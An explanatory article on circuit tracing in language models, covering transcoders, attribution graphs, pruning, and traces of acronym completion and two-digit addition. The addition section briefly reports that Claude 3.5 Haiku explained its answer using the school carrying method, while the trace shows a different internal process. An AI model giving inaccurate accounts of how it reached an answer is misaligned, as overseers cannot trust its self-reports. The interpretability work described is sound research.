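# Circuit tracing in language models and its current limits

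## What circuits, features and sparse dictionaries are

Circuit tracing is a way to explain one output of a language model. Researchers break the model's internal activity on a single prompt into small units that a person can interpret, then work out which units influenced which others in producing the output word. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, whose internal procedures are learned in training rather than written by developers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: cut the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Much of the difficulty starts with the first step, because the obvious parts, such as neurons and layers, often make poor units of explanation.

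### One prompt through a transformer

Most language models are transformers. For example, GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, normally completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. Each token position then carries a running vector, called the residual stream, through the layers. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result back, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added.

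*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses that sum to calculate direct connections between components, even with many layers in between. If one component writes along a direction and a later one reads along a similar direction, multiplying the two sets of weights gives the strength of their connection, which the paper calls a virtual weight.

GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention part consists of heads, which move information from one token position to another. The model needs them for this prompt because it predicts the next word from the residual stream at the final "to", while "Mary" is a dozen tokens earlier. Each head has a QK circuit and an OV circuit. The QK circuit compares the current position with the earlier ones and produces an attention pattern, a set of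 weights that add up to one and determine how much the head reads from each position. The OV circuit determines what the head copies from those positions. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found several late heads in GPT-2 small that copy the name "Mary" to the final position. There, these heads put most of their attention on "Mary" (0.59 on average over many such sentences), and their OV circuits copy whatever name they attend to.

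The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, which in the simplest version outputs zero for anything below a threshold. The neuron then adds its output to the residual stream along its own direction. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

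After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of 49% and ranked it above the other name 99.3% of the time.

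### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Finding out what each neuron responds to explains only part of such a computation, because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are hard to label, and the connections between them are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine them separately.

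The leading explanation for why a single neuron can respond to unrelated concepts is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, ideally one concept. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a dedicated car detector and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

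In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced the effect in small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important, but when they were rarely active, it stored more than two, along directions that were not at right angles to one another.

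A single number can hold two features in superposition, with feature A stored as a positive value and feature B as a negative value. A model can read A by keeping the number if it is positive and outputting zero otherwise, and it can read B by flipping the sign and doing the same. Both readings are perfect as long as A and B never occur together. When they do, they cancel and both are lost. Superposition therefore causes little error if features are sparse, and most concepts are absent from most text.

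It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* said it was very unclear what to generalize from its toy networks, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes that neurons are such a bad unit for circuits. But superposition was the working assumption in 2023 and 2024, and it suggested a remedy.

### What a sparse dictionary does about it

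If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set, it should be possible to learn that set. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) identifies this as sparse dictionary learning, an old mathematical problem. A sparse dictionary is a separate model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates on a given input, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the sum. Training penalizes both inaccurate output and feature activity, so nearly all features are zero on any one token.

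The first widely used kind of sparse dictionary was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which reconstructs the same activations it reads. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied one to a one-layer transformer, decomposing 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to Anthropic's summary of the paper. Researchers guess a feature's label from the texts on which it is most active, so the label can be wrong.

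Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared features with neurons on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model. In the feature circuits, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Crowdworkers also rated the features as more interpretable. However, the comparison overstates the features' advantage, because the feature circuits also included error terms for the 1–15% of variance in the activations that the SAEs did not reconstruct. Marks and colleagues point out that one error term is an entire vector and can carry a lot of uninterpreted information. Performance dropped sharply when they deleted the error terms from the residual stream.

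### Why tracing prefers transcoders

A transcoder has nearly the same design as an SAE and a different target. It reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. Written as the quantity that training makes small, the two look like this:

SAE: ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Transcoder: ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the input vector, z is the list of feature activations, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of their sizes, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity.

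SAEs describe the state before an MLP and the state after it, but they don't explain how the MLP turns one into the other. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP that helps activate another feature after it. An experiment can establish this effect on one prompt, but it can't establish whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether Polish surnames have it on other prompts, because the influence runs through many neurons whose responses change with the input.

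Thresholds also mean that the separate effects of features may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't, and two features each add 0.6 to the input. The total input is 1.2, so the neuron outputs 0.2. Removing either feature reduces the output to zero, so each appears responsible for the whole 0.2. Their separate effects then add up to 0.4, twice the actual output.

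A transcoder steps over those neurons. Its features read from the residual stream and write to it directly, so the amount that one feature adds to a later feature's input at the same token is a simple product:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The first factor, the earlier feature's activation, depends on the prompt. The dot product is the same for every prompt because both vectors are fixed once training ends. It is a virtual weight, here between two units that have readable labels. If the activation is 5 and the virtual weight is 0.4, the earlier feature contributes 2 to the later feature's input. Contributions from different features add up in that input before the later feature's threshold applies, so the computation is still nonlinear.

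Attention needs separate treatment. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 recording a model's attention patterns on one run and holding them fixed on a second, which makes the heads' output a linear function of their input. Dunefsky and colleagues also treat the patterns as fixed. Normalization, a rescaling step inside the model, must also be held fixed. A considerable drawback is that this kind of trace shows what a head copied but not why it attended to that position.

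Transcoder features seem to be no less readable than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. They also worked out what one GPT-2 small feature responded to from weights and activations, without reading any of the text that activated it. They guessed that it responded to semicolons between citations in parentheses, then confirmed this by reading the text.

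Transcoders are weaker on accuracy. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model must pick a later year, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the performance that depends on one important MLP, and doing the same with neurons took far more of them. But the complete transcoder still did worse than the MLP it replaced, and adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. A trace through a transcoder describes an approximation of the model, so finding out whether the model itself takes the same steps requires experiments on it.

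### Circuits and interventions

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. Wang and colleagues use a coarser definition in which the nodes are whole components such as attention heads. Under both definitions, a circuit is a small part of the network that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour.

An intervention tests that supposition by changing an activation inside the original model and observing the effect. The most common form before 2025 was activation patching, which overwrites some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum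 is in" but inserts the saved activation at one layer and one token position. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark it was. If nothing changes, the information is elsewhere.

The effect of switching off a component depends on what value replaces its output. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and later components may rely on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, so they used averages instead. Interventions can also change the mechanism they are meant to measure. When Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that copy the name, other heads that normally do not copy it began to do so.

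### History before and up to March 2025

Circuit research began with vision models. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, argued that researchers could read algorithms from the weights of InceptionV1. Its car detector, for example, responds to windows above wheels. In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic extended this work to transformers, but only to toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. They said they had found MLPs much harder to understand.

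Wang and colleagues moved to a real language model in 2022. They patched backwards from the output and found by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary and John sentences. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search. Its algorithm starts at the output and removes every connection that barely changes the model's predictions when patched. On the later-year task it kept 68 of the 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. People still had to work out what the remaining components did.

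In 2024, two groups used dictionary features instead of those components. Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features and estimated each feature's effect with gradients. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders and the additive rule above.

Two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025 built on the second approach. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method on an 18-layer model. It used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, to draw what it called attribution graphs. The companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model much larger than GPT-2 small. Most later work on circuit tracing starts from these two papers.

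### Three questions for each case

A finished graph can look convincing even when it is wrong, so it helps to ask the same questions about every case. Which behaviour did the researchers trace, on how many prompts, and which interventions support the result? How did the choice of dictionary affect the graph, given that a different dictionary might have divided the same computation into different features? What remained unexplained, whether in the error terms, the frozen attention patterns or steps the graph left out?

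## The tracing method step by step, on a made-up acronym

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their method with an organisation they made up. They gave their 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The model can hardly have memorized this acronym, so it presumably gets the letters from the words in the name. The tokenizer represents capital letters with a separate marker, after which "DAG" is a single token. The model therefore produces all three letters in one step, and one graph covers the whole answer.

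### Training a cross-layer transcoder

In the first step, which is needed only once per model, Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a sparse dictionary whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Features in the transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues write to only one layer. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, which leaves 17 MLP outputs to reconstruct. Each CLT feature has one decoder vector for every output it contributes to, from 17 for a feature in the earliest of these layers to one for a feature in the last.

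The encoder computes the activations of all features at layer ℓ:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at that layer, and each row of the matrix W_enc(ℓ) is one feature's encoder vector. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. The decoder then adds up the contributions of every feature that writes to layer ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) · a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

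The result, ŷ(ℓ), is the dictionary's prediction of the true MLP output y(ℓ). Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

The reconstruction loss sums the error over all layers. The sparsity loss adds a penalty for each active feature i, based on its activation a_i times the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so the penalty for a strongly active feature barely increases if its activation grows. This makes the sparsity loss closer to a count of active features than the older penalty ‖z‖₁, which keeps growing with the activation. Without the decoder length, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. The researchers choose λ and c.

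Their largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute. For Google's open Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 H100 GPU-hours for 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter version, and about 3,844 for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version.

The extra decoder vectors are meant to make explanations shorter. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying information later layers need. A per-layer transcoder represents each round of amplification with new features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", it gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced them all with features in layer 1. On a capital-city analogy like this one, the average path from the prompt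 to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The shorter path is easier to read, but the original model may take the longer one.

### A copy that is exact on one prompt

The replacement model uses the dictionary's predictions in place of all the MLP outputs and runs attention as usual. On a varied set of text passages, its most likely next token matched the original model's 50% of the time. To leave out easy cases, the test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up, because a mistake in one layer changes the inputs to features in later layers.

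A model that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining the original's answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record three things:

- the attention pattern of every head
- the denominator of every normalization step, meaning the number by which the step divides
- the error y − ŷ of the dictionary at every layer and token position

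In the local replacement model, features again replace the MLPs. The recorded attention patterns and denominators are now constants, and each recorded error is added back to its prediction.

The outputs match exactly because the residual stream is the same in both models at every layer. Both models start from the same token vectors. If the residual stream entering a layer is the same in both, the heads' output is the same too, because the attention patterns and denominators come from the original run. The features then have the same activations as when the researchers recorded the errors, so the prediction plus the error is ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y, the original MLP output. The stream leaving the layer is therefore also the same, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits.

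This exact match is not evidence that the dictionary is good. A dictionary whose features never activated would match just as well, because the errors would then contain the entire MLP outputs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that the match also holds only on the prompt being traced, because the errors are specific to that input.

### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph shows the local replacement model. It has an embedding node for each token of the prompt, a feature node for each active feature at each position, and an error node for each layer and position. Output nodes represent the most likely next tokens. Error nodes have no incoming edges because they are recorded constants, so a trace cannot go back past them.

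An edge weight is the amount that a source node s adds to the input of a target node t:

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

Here a_s is the source's activation. If both features are at the same position and the signal stays in the residual stream, w is the virtual weight from the previous section. With a CLT, this is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers before the target's.

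Between different positions, the signal has to pass through attention heads. Suppose a feature on "Digital" has an activation of 4, and a head at the final position reads from "Digital" with an attention weight of 0.5. Suppose also that the feature's decoder vector, after passing through the head's OV circuit, has a dot product of 0.3 with the encoder vector of a feature that promotes an initial D. This route then contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the edge. The full formula adds up all such routes:

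w(s → t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t

Here d_s(ℓ) is the decoder vector the source uses to write to layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. The matrix J(ℓ) combines every route from layer ℓ to the target through residual connections and attention heads.

Nobody has to list the routes one by one. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients when a model is trained, covers them all at once. It works as follows for each target:

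1. Place the target's encoder vector at the layer and position where the target reads.
2. Run backwards through the model, treating attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs as constants.
3. At each earlier layer and position, take the dot product of the resulting vector with whatever the source wrote there: activation times decoder vector for a feature, or the stored vector for a token or an error.

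Stopping the gradient at the MLP outputs limits each edge to direct effects. Otherwise, the gradient would also run through the original neurons, and an edge between two features would include effects that pass through the features in between. For an output node, the starting vector is the direction that raises the token's logit relative to the average logit.

Each backward pass gives all the edges into one target, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. Hanna and Ameisen report that building a graph takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion, when they trace back from at most 7,500 features.

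Anyone can try this without training a dictionary. The open-source library Circuit Tracer computes graphs and runs interventions on open models with existing transcoders (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, *circuit-tracer*, 2025). Anthropic announced its release in May 2025, along with a version on the website Neuronpedia that draws graphs in the browser (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*).

### Influence in a small graph

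Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the next steps are easier to follow on an invented graph with five nodes. Token E feeds feature F, which feeds feature G and also feeds the output directly. Feature G receives some input from an error node X and feeds the output.

| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| E → F | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| F → G | 1.2 | 0.75 |
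| X → G | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| G → output | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| F → output | 0.5 | 0.25 |

As with any transcoder, a feature's total input before the threshold is the sum of the weights into it, so G receives 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6.

The weights give only direct effects, and E has no direct edge to the output at all. To measure indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the total going into the same target. The last column of the table contains the results. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of the path, and adding up all paths from a node to the output gives the node's influence:

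- G: 0.75
- F: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.8125
- E: 1.00 × 0.8125 = 0.8125
- X: 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875

F has slightly more influence than G, although its direct edge to the output is only a third as large as G's. Most of F's influence runs through G.

For a large graph, a matrix does the same calculation. If A contains all the shares, A² contains the strengths of all two-edge paths, A³ those of all three-edge paths, and so on. Their sum is the indirect influence matrix:

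B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix. The shortcut on the right is the matrix version of the school formula 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r), with the first term removed. The series always ends because the graph has no loops. In the small graph, the longest path has three edges, so A⁴ is zero. If there are several output nodes, a node's influence is averaged over them, weighted by each token's probability.

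Because the method takes absolute values, a feature that pushes against the answer gets the same influence as one that pushes equally strongly for it. Influence therefore measures how involved a node is, and one has to check the signs of the original edges to see which way it pushes.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores summarize how much of a graph consists of readable nodes. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that comes from the prompt's tokens and not from error nodes. In the small graph, every path starts at either E or X, so the score is

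0.8125 / (0.8125 + 0.1875) ≈ 0.81

About 81% of the influence can be traced from the prompt to the output. The other 19% starts at an error node and can't be traced back any further.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node that has inputs, it takes the fraction of the input that comes from tokens or features, then averages these fractions with more weight on influential nodes. F and the output receive nothing directly from X, so their fractions are 1. For G the fraction is 0.75. The weights are the influences above, with a weight of 1 for the output:

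(0.8125 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.75 + 1 × 1) / (0.8125 + 0.75 + 1) ≈ 0.93

Completeness is higher than the replacement score here because it counts the output as fully explained, even though some of what G passes to the output came from X. The replacement score traces that part back to X and counts it as unexplained.

A dictionary can do better on both scores even if its reconstructions are slightly less accurate. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared three kinds of dictionary on 300 conversations. The best one on both scores had a slightly larger reconstruction error per token than a standard dictionary (0.167 against 0.162). Only errors that influence the output matter for a graph, and an average over all errors does not separate them from the rest.

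### Pruning

Most nodes in a real graph have very little influence. The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and by default keeps the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by that node's influence, and keeps the edges that account for 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues describe these thresholds as arbitrary and chosen by hand.

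In the small graph, the influences add up to 2.5625. E and F together account for 63% of this total, and adding G brings the share to 93%, so the 80% threshold removes only X. A 60% threshold would also remove G, and with it the strongest edge to the output.

The scores can account for such losses. In a joint report by researchers from five organisations who replicated and extended the method, Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues transferred the output of every removed node to an error node before computing replacement scores for pruned graphs. If G is removed from the small graph in this way, 1.5 of the output's total input of 2.0 comes from an error node, and the replacement score falls from 0.81 to 0.25.

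Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a real prompt similar to the running example, in which the model completes the acronym IASG:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Adding more nodes quickly yields smaller gains in completeness. Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises it by 0.12, while the last 99 nodes add only 0.04. But the default graph, which is about the size a person can study closely, still leaves 30% of the influence-weighted input unexplained by this measure. Graphs for longer prompts are often much larger. With the default settings, pruning typically keeps about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges, which can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

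A sparser dictionary would also make graphs smaller, but too much sparsity in training reduces accuracy. Shabalin and colleagues recommend getting part of the reduction from sparsity in training and part from pruning afterward. They estimate that a dictionary should have about five to ten times as many active features as the finished graph should contain, with pruning removing the rest.

### Labels and supernodes

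A computer can do all the steps up to this point. The remaining nodes are features identified only by number, so people have to work out what they represent. Ameisen and colleagues look at the texts on which a feature is most active, the output tokens it promotes, and the other features it connects to.

Features near the input are usually the easiest to label, since many respond to one particular word. Many features near the output are also easy because they promote one particular token, and the paper gives them labels such as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work. The researchers sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but they generally found human labels more reliable.

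Automatic labels can be wrong because a feature may be about the next token rather than the one on which it is active. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a Gemma 2 feature that an older labelling method described as "citation numbers". In the example texts, the token right after the feature's strongest activation was always "8". A new method that also uses the following tokens labelled the feature "say 8".

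Three features in the acronym graph are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalization, but all that matters here is that the word starts with a D. All three also have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into a supernode and treat it as a single unit.

Grouping features into supernodes takes judgement, so two careful analysts could draw different simplified diagrams from the same graph. The researchers want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction, but whether features play the same role depends on the prompt. In a graph about Michael Jordan, they included a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. They also tried to form groups automatically, for example by clustering features with similar decoder vectors,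 but found no automatic method that covered all the groupings they needed.

### What the acronym graph showed

After grouping, the graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place: "say D_" for a D at the start, "say _A" for an A in second place, and a similar group for the final G. Some of these feed an intermediate group, "say DA_", and the paths then lead to "say DAG" and the output token. The step from a word to its letter crosses token positions, so it runs through attention heads, which copy information about the word to the final position. Features there amplify the part that concerns the word's first letter.

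Each word also has a direct edge to the output, which represents information that attention heads carry to the end without going through any later feature. Two more groups of features help the model write an acronym at all. One is active inside acronyms, and the other responds to an N at the start of one. The second group helps because the prompt already contains the N, so the model must continue with the next letter.

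"National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly through its effect on the attention patterns, which the graph cannot represent because those patterns are frozen. If they are right, the graph is missing whatever makes the model start from the second word.

### What is exact and what is a hypothesis

Some properties of the graph hold by construction. The local replacement model gives the same output as the original on this prompt, and the edges into each feature add up to its input. The edge weights are also exact as long as the attention patterns and normalization denominators stay fixed. The influence scores are calculated correctly from those weights, but using absolute values and shares is a choice, so the scores are better read as a ranking than as measured effects.

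The claim that the original model produces "DAG" by these steps is a hypothesis, because two procedures can agree on one input and still work differently. For example, x + x and x × x both give 4 when x is 2, but give 6 and 9 when x is 3. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how similarly the local replacement model and the original respond when something changes. Even a faithful graph would describe only one run of the model, so it would not establish that the model writes every acronym this way.

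### Suppressing the words

Researchers test the graph by changing features inside the original model and comparing the effects with those in the graph. This is harder with a CLT because each feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3. Changing what it writes to layer 2 may alter what the original MLP in layer 3 computes. If researchers also add the feature's own change at layer 3, they count the effect twice.

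Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers, and adjust the recorded MLP outputs in that range by the amount that the changed feature would write differently.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these adjusted values, keep the attention patterns fixed, and let the MLPs after the range respond freely.

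Because the values inside the range are fixed, the change can't have knock-on effects there, so it matters where the range ends. The "Analytics" features act mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. Suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore have the most effect if the range ends just before layer 13. If the range also covers the later groups, they can't respond, and the measured effect shrinks.

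For the main experiments, the researchers multiplied the activation of every feature in a supernode by −1 instead of setting it to zero, which in their experience often changes the output too little. Suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened "say DA_", as expected from the graph.

Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. With fixed attention patterns, the first effect along an edge is almost guaranteed. In the small graph, multiplying F by −1 changes the input of G from 1.6 to −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8, so we can predict from arithmetic alone that G switches off. For the same reason, the drop in the acronym's "say D_" features after suppressing "Digital" is weak evidence. Effects further along the path are stronger evidence about the original model because they depend on how its MLPs respond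 to the change. In the small graph, if the MLPs stop promoting the output as G's edge predicts, that is real evidence for the graph.

For each supernode, the researchers also chose the end of the range that reduced the output most. The size of each effect is therefore a best case, and its direction is more trustworthy. Even so, suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at −1 barely changed the logit of "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the groups, since "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six. When they increased the factor for "say _A" to −5, the output changed. This supports a role for the feature, but an activation of minus five times its normal value is far from anything that occurs when the model runs without intervention.

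## Two-digit addition, where a trace can be checked on every input

The acronym graph described one run of a model, and nobody can list every name the model might have to abbreviate. But there are exactly 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can run all of them and record what every feature does on each one. Ameisen and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", and Haiku answered every sum correctly. Their 18-layer model got 98.6% right, but it is much less accurate without the "calc:" prefix.

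For each feature they drew an operand plot, a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Each cell's shading shows how strongly the feature activates at the "=" token for that pair of numbers. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had used such plots for single neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. A feature that responds to one first number, whatever the second is, appears as a stripe. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 appears as 100 evenly spaced dots.

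An operand plot completely describes what the feature does on this task, unlike a label guessed from sample texts. The plot doesn't cover the feature's behaviour in other text.

### Tracing 36 + 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" splits the problem into parts that run in parallel. In the labels below, an underscore stands for any digits and "~" means "approximately".

The last-digit path starts from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. These features activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates a "sum = _5" feature. This path contains no information about whether the answer is 15, 95 or 195.

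Two other paths use the numbers' approximate sizes, one more coarsely than the other. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates a "sum ~92" feature.

The paths meet in late layers, where "sum ~92" and "sum = _5" together support a "sum = _95" feature and the output 95. The estimate can be rough, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to anything between 90 and 100. The model also doesn't need to carry the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, since an estimate based on the whole numbers already includes it. But when Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1.

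### Why there is a lookup step

Ameisen and colleagues call "_6 + _9" a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a memorized addition table. A single feature, such as "sum = _5", can't read both numbers directly.

A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose it receives u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3:

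u(1) + v(4) > θ

u(2) + v(3) > θ

Adding the two lines and regrouping the terms gives:

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 2θ

If two numbers add up to more than 2θ, at least one of them is greater than θ. The feature must therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds up to 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. Any feature that is active on two different sums must also be active on at least one of the two sums made by swapping their second numbers.

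The "_6 + _9" feature satisfies the constraint. If it receives 1 when the first number ends in 6, another 1 when the second ends in 9, and has a threshold of 1.5, it is active only when both digits match. Swapping the second numbers of 36 + 59 and 46 + 29 gives 36 + 29 and 46 + 59, which also match. A "sum = _5" feature in a later layer can then take input from the lookup features for the ten ordered pairs of last digits whose sum ends in 5. Any one of those lookup features is enough to activate it.

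The proof assumes that the contributions of the two numbers are added together. It therefore explains why a dictionary built from such features must contain an intermediate step, but it doesn't show that the original model has one.

### Suppressing parts of the sum

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied groups of features by −1 in Haiku, with attention patterns fixed as in the acronym experiments. Suppressing the "_6" features also suppressed the rest of the last-digit path, including "sum = _5" and "sum = _95", but left "sum ~92" mostly intact. Haiku then output 98 with high confidence.

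The tens digit is still correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. But when "_9" was suppressed, Haiku answered 91, not the 92 it would give if it had used the remaining 6 twice. Both results support the claim that the two kinds of path are separate, because changing the last-digit features changed the last digit and preserved the tens digit. They don't establish how the model chooses a last digit when one of its inputs is missing, partly because setting a feature to −1 times its normal value is not the same as removing it.

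In the reverse experiment, suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate size weakened the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" lookup features spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing "sum = _95" spread them over a wider range, which may be the one that "sum ~92" supports.

These experiments all use 36 + 59. The other 9,999 runs show when each feature is active, but they don't show that suppressing it would have the corresponding effect on every sum.

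### From one sum to all of them

A general account of addition needs connections that don't depend on the prompt. Virtual weights qualify because they are computed only from the features' decoder and encoder vectors. However, they cover only direct connections at a single token position and leave out the information that attention heads move between positions.

For addition, these weights are easy to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense from the operand plots. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from lookup features such as "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _8". Lookup features also promote matching outputs directly, without going through a sum feature. Almost no feature represents the full answer before the last few layers.

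Nikankin and colleagues had described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules that each favour some answers. The virtual weights also show how the rules connect, so Ameisen and colleagues call the result a "graph of heuristics".

Outside such a narrow task, virtual weights are much harder to interpret. In the 18-layer model, the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many led to features they couldn't interpret or that had no clear relation to games.

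### Why unrelated features have large weights between them

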